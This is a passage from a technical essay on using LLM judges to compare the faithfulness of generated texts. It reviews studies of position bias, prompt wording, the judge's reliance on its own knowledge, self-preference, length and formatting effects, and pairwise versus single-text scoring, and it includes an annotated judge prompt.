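| PPO with more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO lost to the PPO model when GPT-4 judged with the simple prompt, but won with the concise prompt, as it did with human judges. The DPO comparison had 272 human responses, and with a sample of that size both GPT-4 figures are compatible with an even split. Still, the concise prompt brought two of the three GPT-4 win rates closer to the human ones.

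The concise prompt changed how often GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs only slightly, from 70% to 67% for DPO, from 77% to 79% for fine-tuning and from 86% to 85% for PPO. However, GPT-4's errors balanced out better with the concise prompt. People agreed with each other on only 65% of the DPO comparisons, which left little room for improvement on DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges. That choice is sensible, but the prompt that does better on one set of items may not be the better one on another.

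Later papers copied the prompt, with changes. *Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (2024) uses it almost word for word. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) keeps the criterion but adds a tie option and a warning about position bias. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) adds an instruction to consult a human-written reference summary.

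That last change would be risky in a faithfulness comparison. Human-written summaries often contain unsupported details, as the BBC's did, and a judge given one as a reference might accept the same detail in a generated text. Wide use of a prompt is also not evidence that it works on a new task. None of these prompts tells the judge to assess faithfulness, and the request for concision could lead the judge to prefer the shorter of two equally faithful texts.

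### Reasons before the verdict

SCOPE's prompts require a letter and no explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence its verdict only if it comes before the letter.

In a 2023 study of chatbot answers, Wang and colleagues compared asking the judge for its explanation before its scores with asking for it afterwards. Explaining first raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority from 52.7% to 56.5%, at the same cost, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. The study used only 80 questions, so GPT-4's gain is about three questions.

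Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether a judge needs to write reasons. They had the model judge with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. In both cases, they took the probabilities that the model gave to the possible verdicts and averaged them over both orders of the texts. They used 2,985 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, each with a known better answer, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.

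| Judge | Test | No explanation | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | MT-Bench | 33.4% | 75.4% |

The small models needed the explanation, and without it Prometheus-2-7B did worse than chance. The explanation improved GPT-4o's results on one test and worsened them on the other. The pattern was the same, with smaller differences, when the program read only the chosen verdict, as in Duong and colleagues' work.

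Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning also makes a judge more certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on RewardBench was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. After writing an explanation that favors one text, the model almost always gives that text nearly all the probability, even if the choice was close. A researcher who wants to measure how strongly a judge prefers a text may therefore get a better estimate without the explanation.

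These tests measured general preference. Written notes might help more when checking a text against its source, because the judge has to look up one claim after another, but these results don't show that. The prompt also no longer fully controls how much a judge reasons before answering, because judges such as GPT-5-mini have a separate setting for it.

#### Quoting evidence before choosing

An explanation can also rationalise a choice that the judge made for some other reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three prompts for comparing summaries:

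- The direct prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation.
- The criteria prompt names accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then asks for a verdict and a short explanation.
- The evidence prompt first asks for notes on each criterion, with quotations from the document or the summaries. The judge then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

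In most of the tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was the right answer. All three prompts allowed ties, but the judges almost never declared one with the direct prompt. They declared ties on 71 to 84% of pairs with the criteria prompt and on 82 to 94% with the evidence prompt.

The judges also saw labels stating whether a language model or an older extraction program had written each summary. At first the labels were swapped. When Tapwal and colleagues corrected them and left the summaries the same, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts with the direct prompt, 76 to 82% with the criteria prompt, and 5 to 22% with the evidence prompt.

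In a further test, they padded one summary with redundant text. This raised its share of wins by 4 to 11 percentage points with the direct prompt, 9 to 14 with the criteria prompt and at most 2 with the evidence prompt. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had nearly the same effects. Naming several qualities in the prompt thus made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because they counted padding as completeness and a confident tone as fluency. SCOPE's prompts name only faithfulness, which may be an advantage.

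Whether the judge writes its verdict or its reasoning first may explain part of the difference between the criteria and evidence prompts. In the printed criteria prompt, the "verdict" field comes before the "explanation" field, so a judge that follows the format gives its verdict before writing any reasons. The evidence prompt is the only one that puts the notes before the verdict.

The results also favour caution over accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on the equal pairs and never revise a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and all five judges are much weaker than GPT-4.

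Written reasons let a person check GPT-4's judgment, whether or not they make it more accurate. In one comparison from the DPO paper, about a Reddit post on low-calorie pasta, GPT-4's stated reason for preferring a summary was that it did not assume the writer needed to lose weight. This is a poor reason because the post came from r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, and nobody could have noticed it if GPT-4 had output only a letter.

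### The same question in different words

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both to be answered yes or no.

Each judge saw each item four times, twice with each wording, to separate the effect of wording from chance variation. The effect of wording is

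agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same score on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of reworded prompts.

A small loss doesn't always mean that a judge is stable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 2.2 points on the same task, but it gave the same score on just 74.2% of repeats. Its verdicts already varied so much that rewording had little left to disturb. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where repeat agreement was below 90%. The averages for the rest were:

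| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two chatbot answers | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scores to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. This is a reason to ask for A, B or a tie instead of a rating. The loss also varied widely between judges. On the truth of statements, Gemma-4-31B lost 1.2 points and Magistral-Small lost 14.0.

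In all four tasks, the judges assessed factuality rather than faithfulness, because the statements came without a source. None of the 25 judges was an OpenAI model. The two tasks that offered a choice between A and B are the closest to SCOPE's procedure, so their losses give a rough idea of how much rewording could change a published result. If rewording switched 4.5% of verdicts from one text to the other, all in the same direction, the win margin would move by 9 percentage points, because each switch takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. That could erase SCOPE's lead of 5.45 points on FeTaQA but not its lead of 17.32 points on ToTTo. In practice, many of the changes would probably cancel out.

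Two smaller tests gave similar results. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a large Qwen3.5 model judged the opinions expressed in 299 conversations, once with each of two versions of a system prompt. It gave the same verdict both times on 275 of them, or 92.0%. The other 24 verdicts changed in several directions, and some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Different judge models agreed with one another less often, on 77 to 90% of conversations, so the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of prompt.

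*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared an "impartial judge" prompt with one that asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator", running each 20 times on ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts on several questions, and the second prompt generally made the judges less consistent. But the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the role description may not have caused these differences.

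Anyone planning a large evaluation can run the same check on a small sample. Judging 200 pairs twice with the original prompt and once with a reworded one takes 600 calls. If the win margin changes a lot with the new wording, the result depends on the prompt, and reporting both margins is more honest than choosing one.

### An annotated prompt

The following prompt is for comparing two descriptions of a table when omissions don't count as errors. It combines elements from these studies, but nobody has tested the combination. Words in capitals stand for text that a program fills in.

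| Line of the prompt | Basis |
|---|---|
| Compare two descriptions of a table. | Convention. SCOPE's prompts assign the role of a competition judge, but the evidence here doesn't show that a role helps. |
| Table title: TITLE. Row 1: COLUMN = VALUE; COLUMN = VALUE. Row 2: … | Reasoning from SCOPE's samples, where a flat list separates candidates from their votes and films from their years. |
| Description A: TEXT. Description B: TEXT. | The letters are a convention. The program should randomise and record the order, or run both orders, because of position bias. |
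| A description is faithful if everything it says can be inferred from the table. | SCOPE's definition in simpler words. A definition is needed because "faithful" has several meanings. |
| Use only the table. A true claim that the table does not support is an error. | Follows from the definition. SCOPE's prompts don't tell the judge to set aside what it knows. |
| Ignore omissions, length and style. | Reasoning from SCOPE's samples, where GPT-4 often chose the fuller text. The instruction may not be enough, since GPT-4 still favoured one position when the prompt warned against it. |
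| For each description, list every unsupported claim and quote the cells you checked. | Tapwal and colleagues' results with small judges, and Wang and colleagues' with GPT-4. The benefit for stronger judges is uncertain. |
| Then choose the description with fewer unsupported claims. If the numbers are equal, answer "Tie". | Convention. It settles what to do when both texts have errors, but it gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong diagnosis. |
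| Answer in JSON with the fields "errors_A", "errors_B" and "preferred_text", in that order. | JSON is a convention. The order of the fields puts the evidence before the verdict. |

The prompt contains no worked examples. Zheng and colleagues found that including three examples made GPT-4's judgments more consistent but did not make them agree more with human judgments. Each example also makes every call longer.

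Under these rules, text A wins the comparison about The Plough, because the garden is the only unsupported claim in either text. The program can also count the claims in the two lists itself and flag any reply whose letter doesn't match the counts.

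## Biases that swapping does not remove

Swapping two texts changes only their positions. A bias toward longer text, or toward text that agrees with what the judge learned in training, will be the same in both orders.

The formula from *BayesJudge* shows what happens. Suppose θ, the preference for text X's content, now stands only for faithfulness, and a new term, λ, stands for some other feature of X that attracts the judge, such as its length. With β still the pull of the first slot, the log-odds that the judge picks X are then

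2θ + 2λ + 2β when X comes first, and 2θ + 2λ − 2β when X comes second.

The average is 2θ + 2λ, so the effect of position cancels but λ remains. If the texts are equally faithful (θ = 0) and λ = 0.5, the average corresponds to picking X 73% of the time. A large λ also makes the same text win in both orders, which lowers the flip rate and makes the judge look more reliable. The effect of λ cancels over a whole test set only if the feature is about equally common in both systems' texts.

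Researchers detect such a bias by changing one feature of a text, keeping its meaning the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed tests like this for 12 kinds of bias. In one test, a language model lengthens an answer without adding information. In another, it adds an invented book citation to the weaker answer. The second test would have to be interpreted differently in a faithfulness comparison, because an invented citation is an unsupported claim and should count against the text.

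### The judge's own knowledge

For faithfulness, the most important of these biases is the judge's reliance on what it learned in training. This reliance can lead the judge to accept a claim that is true but has no support in the source, such as "produced in Finland" in the description of the Nokia phone. The judge may also reject a claim that correctly reports something odd in the source.

Suppose a source table has been altered to give Sydney as the capital of Australia. One text names Sydney and the other names Canberra. A judge that relies on memory picks Canberra in both orders, so the unfaithful text wins consistently. The same conflict can arise without deliberate alteration, when the data contain a mistake or are newer than the judge's training.

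#### Remembered statements

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested language models on entailment, the relation that defines faithfulness. They gave each model two short statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. Separately, they asked whether the second statement was true, false or unknown.

They then changed the first statement so that the second should no longer follow. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. GPT-3.5 still classified the second statement as following from the first in 41.3% of cases where it judged the second statement to be true, and in 18.8% of the other cases. The ratio was also about two to one for LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. In a manual check, about a tenth of the altered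 pairs were valid entailments, so some of these answers were correct.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference. The two rates fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4 with the original pairs. They used a majority vote of the other three models to estimate what GPT-4 would remember. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which combines the share of entailments it found with the share of its "yes" answers that were right. It scored 85.1 where the estimated memory pointed to the right answer and 67.6 where it pointed to the wrong one. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 62.0 on the second group.

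*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this bias is harmful only when the model does not already believe the first statement, because a true second statement usually follows from a true first one. This is a good reason to worry most about odd data, but the argument is statistical and doesn't cover true details that a text adds to its source. For example, the Nokia data can be entirely correct and still not include where the phone was made.

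#### Swapped reference answers

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested judges more directly by giving 13 of them a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judges had to mark the candidate correct if it matched the reference and incorrect if not.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell", a name taken at random from the answers to other questions. They tested each reference with one candidate that matched it and one that matched the other reference. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 1,000 questions from the NQ-Open data set.

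| Judge | True reference, true answer (accept) | True reference, false answer (reject) | False reference, true answer (reject) | False reference, matching false answer (accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4 | 95.7 | 74.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.4 | 98.1 | 83.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

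When given a false reference, GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the answers that matched it, which is like rejecting a faithful report of odd data. Other judges made the opposite error and accepted true answers that contradicted the reference. On a set of science questions with false references, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-4B-think had similar accuracy (56.7% and 58.3%), but GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 68% of the matching answers, while Qwen-3-4B-think wrongly accepted 76% of the true answers.

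*Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, also found that some judges reported too many faithfulness errors and others too few. The study doesn't trace the judges' mistakes to their knowledge.

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. False references lowered its accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four data sets, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that every judge lost a substantial amount. On NQ-Open, most of its remaining errors were accepting true answers that it should have rejected (it accepted 7.4% of them). Such errors are more worrying in a judge that has to catch additions.

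Larger models did not always do better. On NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7. Training a model to reason may matter more than size, since Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points and its reasoning version lost 7.2.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' knowledge caused the errors. When the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. If the same holds for data-to-text generation, judges should make more errors on ToTTo's Wikipedia tables than on a small restaurant's database entry.

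Random replacements, such as Bing Russell in *The Jungle Book*, are an extreme test because real data rarely contain anything so strange. Lee and colleagues also tried plausible replacements, such as saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". GPT-4o lost 13.0 points on NQ-Open with plausible replacements, compared with 37.3 with random ones.

#### What a stricter prompt can do

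Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when they replaced the true references with false ones.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | Science, random | Science, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
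| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |

The explicit instruction reduced the loss in all four columns, but by less than half. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the loss for plausible replacements and increased it for random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

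This is a risk for prompts that ask for written evidence before the verdict. Making the judge quote the source might reduce it, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

#### How far this evidence applies

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its prompt, gives another example from question answering. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage gave the same answer but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer under evaluation repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

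On 50 answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.90 between the annotators. Fifty answers are too few to measure that gap precisely, and some of the disagreements may have had other causes. Sun and colleagues warn that newer models could be worse judges, partly because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy when it had to answer from memory and the passage contradicted that memory. With plausible passages, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. But that loss came from relying too much on the passage, whereas a faithfulness judge that answers from memory relies too little on the source. In a more relevant test, GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, and it did about 31 points worse with implausible passages than with ones that matched its memory. But answering is a different task from judging, and GPT-5 did well as a judge in the study by Lee and colleagues.

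None of these experiments compares two descriptions of a table, and Lee and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to summarisation. An odd fact that both texts report may do little harm in a comparison, because it gives the judge no reason to prefer either text. The risk of a wrong verdict is greatest when one text reports the fact as the source gives it and the other "corrects" it.

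A researcher can test whether the judge relies on the source table or on its own memory by altering existing data. In the item about Ranil Wickremesinghe, a program could change his vote share in the table from 48.43% to 61.20%, then make the same change in one of two otherwise identical sentences. The judge should pick the sentence with the new figure, whichever order the sentences come in. A few dozen such pairs would be enough for the test.

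Replacing names with labels such as "location X" is a possible remedy, but it can also make the model miss real entailments. McKenna and colleagues compared scores on pairs where memory helped with scores on pairs where it misled, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For GPT-3.5, labels narrowed the gap from 74.2 to 48.3 points, but the share of real entailments it recognised also fell, from 92.3% to 75.7%.

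### The judge's own writing and familiar writing

A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. GPT-4 wrote neither text in the SCOPE comparison, but the summaries it judged in DiverseSumm included its own.

In tests on news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that a model's ability to recognise its own text was correlated with its preference for that text. But a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

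Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three people rated each answer too. A regression estimated how each judge's scores depended on the human ratings and on who had written the answer. In simplified form, it was

judge's score = constant + b × human score + γ × own + φ × family

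Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model of the same family did. γ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer over another answer with the same human score.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness. These effects were small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.00. But the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount, so the bias could change their ranking. Most models showed less bias on summaries than on open-ended questions. The judges scored texts one at a time, and their bias may differ when they compare two.

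Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies overstated the bias. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes pick its own by chance. They therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the same opponent:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

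Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-4's self-preference became negative. It picked its own worse summary 49.2% of the time on CNN articles and 47.2% on XSum, about 18 and 23 points less often than it picked other models' worse summaries.

The two GPT-4 results are based on only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were worse. Other judges did keep a clear bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points on multiple-choice exam questions.

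Judges may be responding to a familiar style rather than to authorship. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training affect self-preference. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with the preferences of a judge, M-Prometheus-14B, on multiple-choice answers in English and Chinese. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity explained roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also tended to prefer English answers when perplexity was equal.

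The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the systems being compared. When the systems come from many families, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest a panel of judges from several of them. With enough human ratings, a researcher can also estimate γ and φ and subtract them from the judge's scores.

### Length

Judges often prefer longer text, as they did at first in the *Guardian* study, but longer text can also be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that this link effectively disappeared once they controlled for human ratings. The judges seem to have rewarded length about as much as people did, though both could share a bias toward it.

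DiverseSumm gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. GPT-4 almost never preferred summaries padded with repetition to the originals. A preference for length may therefore depend on what the judge is asked, and may be weaker when the judge has to check claims.

A longer text should do worse on faithfulness if its claims are no more reliable, because it has more chances to include an unsupported one. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a text with four claims is entirely faithful 81% of the time, and one with eight claims 66% of the time. Equal win rates for long and short texts therefore don't prove that the judge ignores length.

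One remedy is to make the systems write texts of similar length, as Zarei and colleagues did. If the texts already exist, a researcher can report the win margin separately for pairs in which system X wrote the longer text and pairs in which it wrote the shorter one. This requires no extra calls to the judge.

### Formatting and fluency

A bullet mark can affect a verdict on faithfulness. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (July 2026), Ballı showed three judges two versions of an answer that differed only in a bullet mark at the start of one, and asked which was more faithful. The table shows how often they chose the version with the bullet.

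| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

The judges differed widely, and DeepSeek's preference reversed as the answers got longer. But Ballı kept the two versions in a fixed order, so the figures also include any preference for a position. A judge that always chose the same position would score either 0% or 100%, so Gemini's results may be unrelated to the bullet. The judges also couldn't choose a tie, although a tie was the right answer.

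A program can solve this problem by removing the formatting from both texts before the judge sees them. Fluency is harder to remove. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a faithfulness prompt that instructs the judge to rely strictly on the source and to ignore grammar, fluency, style and length. Such an instruction may not be enough, as with instructions about position and knowledge.

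#### Reading the test items

Tests of bias can mislead. Ballı first used language models to write false answers in Turkish and paired them with true ones. GLM-5.2's accuracy appeared to drop from 96% in English to 64% in Turkish. The drop remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, but disappeared when a different model wrote the false answers. These results seemed to confirm that GLM had trouble with one model's writing.

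A setting meant to limit the judges' replies to five tokens had also cut off the false answers that DeepSeek wrote. About 81% of them began with a stock phrase such as "of course" and broke off, and another 12% repeated the true answer. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's items rose from 61% to 100%.

Ballı found the fault only by reading the items, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item among n is

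1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reading 15 items would have a 99.5% chance of revealing a fault that affects 30% of them, but only a 79% chance of revealing one that affects 10%.

When a program makes the changes, it can also check them. Ballı had a program change a number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately leave the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 unchanged sentences. The same check would work for the altered vote share, although it can't tell whether a change makes a sentence unnatural.

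### Why saying less can win

Some results that look like judge bias are caused by the question the judge is asked. If the judge is told to penalize only unsupported claims, a text that makes fewer claims can have a better chance of winning.

Suppose the source contains eight facts. System A tries to report all of them, and each of its claims has a 5% chance of being unsupported. System B reports only three, and each of its claims has an 8% chance. A perfect judge counts the unsupported claims and picks the text with fewer.

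| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per text | 8 | 3 |
| Chance that a claim is unsupported | 5% | 8% |
| Average unsupported claims per text | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons won | 15% | 27% |
| Source facts reported correctly | 95% | 35% |

The other 57% of comparisons are ties. System B wins more often than it loses, although its individual claims are less reliable and it leaves out most of the source. Swapping the order of the texts does not change this result, and using a better judge would not change it either.

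Copying is another safe strategy, because a sentence taken directly from the source is almost always supported by it. The SCOPE model often quotes BBC articles, which may have helped it. A system that rewrites the source in its own words could introduce an error in any sentence, and its faithfulness rating doesn't improve because of the rewording.

In SCOPE's samples, GPT-4 sometimes preferred the fuller text when both seemed faithful, which would favour systems that say more. The win margin combines this preference with any difference in faithfulness, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

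For this reason, researchers should measure coverage separately:

coverage = source facts that the text reports correctly / source facts that it should report

The highlighted cells in ToTTo provide the list of facts, but with a news summary someone first has to decide which points matter. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people rate completeness and faithfulness separately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.47 for completeness, compared with an average of 0.28 across all six qualities in the study. This suggests that people can judge completeness with at least moderate consistency.

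Copying is easier to measure, since a program can count how many of a text's four-word sequences also appear in the source. If the system judged more faithful has lower coverage or copies much more, a researcher can repeat the comparison using only pairs with similar coverage and copying. If the system's lead disappears in those pairs, it probably came from covering less of the source or copying more of it.

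## Comparing two texts or checking each one alone

A pairwise verdict doesn't show how many errors either text contains, where they are or how serious they are, and both texts may be unfaithful.

### What a win rate leaves open

The table gives two invented sets of results for the same 100 items. In both, a perfect judge counts the unsupported claims in each text and picks the one with fewer.

| Items | Verdict | Case 1: errors in X's text and Y's text | Case 2: errors in X's text and Y's text |
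|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | X wins | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 20 | Tie | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 20 | Y wins | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

System X has a win margin of 40 points in both cases, even though all of its texts contain an error in case 1 and only 20 do in case 2.

A perfect judge's verdict guarantees only that the losing text has at least one error. SCOPE won 35.0% of its comparisons on ToTTo and lost 17.7%. If GPT-4 had judged perfectly, at least 35.0% of the baseline's sentences and at least 17.7% of SCOPE's would contain errors, but either figure could be as high as 100%. Even the lower limits are uncertain, because GPT-4 sometimes chose the fuller of two faithful texts.

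A system can make far fewer errors than its rivals and still make at least one in most of its texts. For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on the same tasks. Human annotators found an average of 1.39 errors per text for GPT-3.5, compared with 2.58 to 3.85 for the open models. GPT-3.5 would probably have won most pairwise comparisons, yet 60.6% of its texts contained at least one error. Someone deciding whether to publish such texts unchecked needs to know that percentage, which can't be worked out from a win rate.

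A win rate also depends on the baseline, so readers can't compare win rates from papers that use different baselines. They can still compare the share of texts with an error if the papers use the same data and the same way of finding errors.

### Evidence that comparison works better

Liusie and colleagues tested both protocols with open models of up to 13 billion parameters. For scoring, the judge rated each text from 1 to 10. For comparison, it judged every pair of texts in both orders, and the researchers ranked the texts by the share of comparisons each one won.

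The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for the two qualities closest to faithfulness. One is the consistency of SummEval news summaries with their articles. The other is whether descriptions of WebNLG data mean the same as the data.

| Judge | Summaries, scoring | Summaries, comparison | Data-to-text, scoring | Data-to-text, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 19.8 | 47.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
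| FlanT5-11B | 11.2 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 9.0 | 24.6 | 17.0 | −5.3 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 6.9 | 39.9 | 5.6 | 53.5 |

Comparing two summaries worked better than checking each one alone for all four judges. It also helped on podcast transcripts, where Llama2-chat-13B's correlation for individual summaries rose from 25.3 to 45.5.

On data-to-text generation, comparison helped the two larger judges and hurt the two smaller ones. FlanT5-3B picked whichever description came first in 85 to 89% of these comparisons, depending on the prompt, so its choices depended little on the content. Older metrics did better than any of these judges. The NLI score of Dušek and Kasner reached 63.7, and METEOR, which matches words against a human-written reference, reached 62.7.

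Scoring was also at a disadvantage in this test because each summary received a whole-number score, while its rank by comparison depended on 30 verdicts, two against each of 15 other summaries. When Liusie and colleagues used more detailed scoring prompts and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, Llama2-chat-7B reached 29.4 on consistency, higher than its result for comparison.

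The large number of verdicts explains only a little of the advantage, though. When FlanT5-3B judged coherence, it ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly by comparing only the two summaries in each pair, and 70.9% by using comparisons among all 16 summaries.

### Evidence that comparison amplifies bias

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on pairs of chatbot answers designed to mislead it. The judge did better when it scored each answer alone, with the higher score winning, than when it compared the two directly. The 319 pairs came from LLMBar-Adversarial, where one answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. They also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench.

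| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On misleading pairs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the ordinary form of the model that judged SCOPE, agreed with people 5 percentage points more often when it scored each answer alone. On ordinary pairs, it agreed with them 13 points more often when it compared the two answers.

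Scoring may do worse on ordinary pairs partly because whole-number scores often tie. Jeong and colleagues checked this on 358 other pairs by averaging the possible scores, which makes ties unlikely. GPT-4 was still right more often when it compared the two texts (95.8% of pairs) than when it scored each one alone (88.6%).

Comparing two answers can lead GPT-3.5 to choose the worse one. In one case, the instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers, it chose the list because it covered more. When it assessed the list alone, it criticised the answer for giving several examples instead of one.

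The judge often chose the worse answer even after correctly describing what was wrong with it. This happened in 64 of the 100 explanations that Jeong and colleagues read, all of which had led to a wrong verdict.

#### Assessing each text before comparing

Their remedy, PREPAIR, combines the two protocols. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. It then compares the answers with both assessments in the prompt.

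PREPAIR raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The stronger judges gained less, with GPT-4 rising from 77.7% to 80.9% and GPT-4o from 85.9% to 86.2%. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

Jeong and colleagues also had the judge write both assessments in one call, with both answers in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini then reached only 68.7%, so nearly all of its gain came from hiding the other answer. Asking the judge to list the errors in each text as part of a comparison may miss this benefit, because both texts are still in the prompt.

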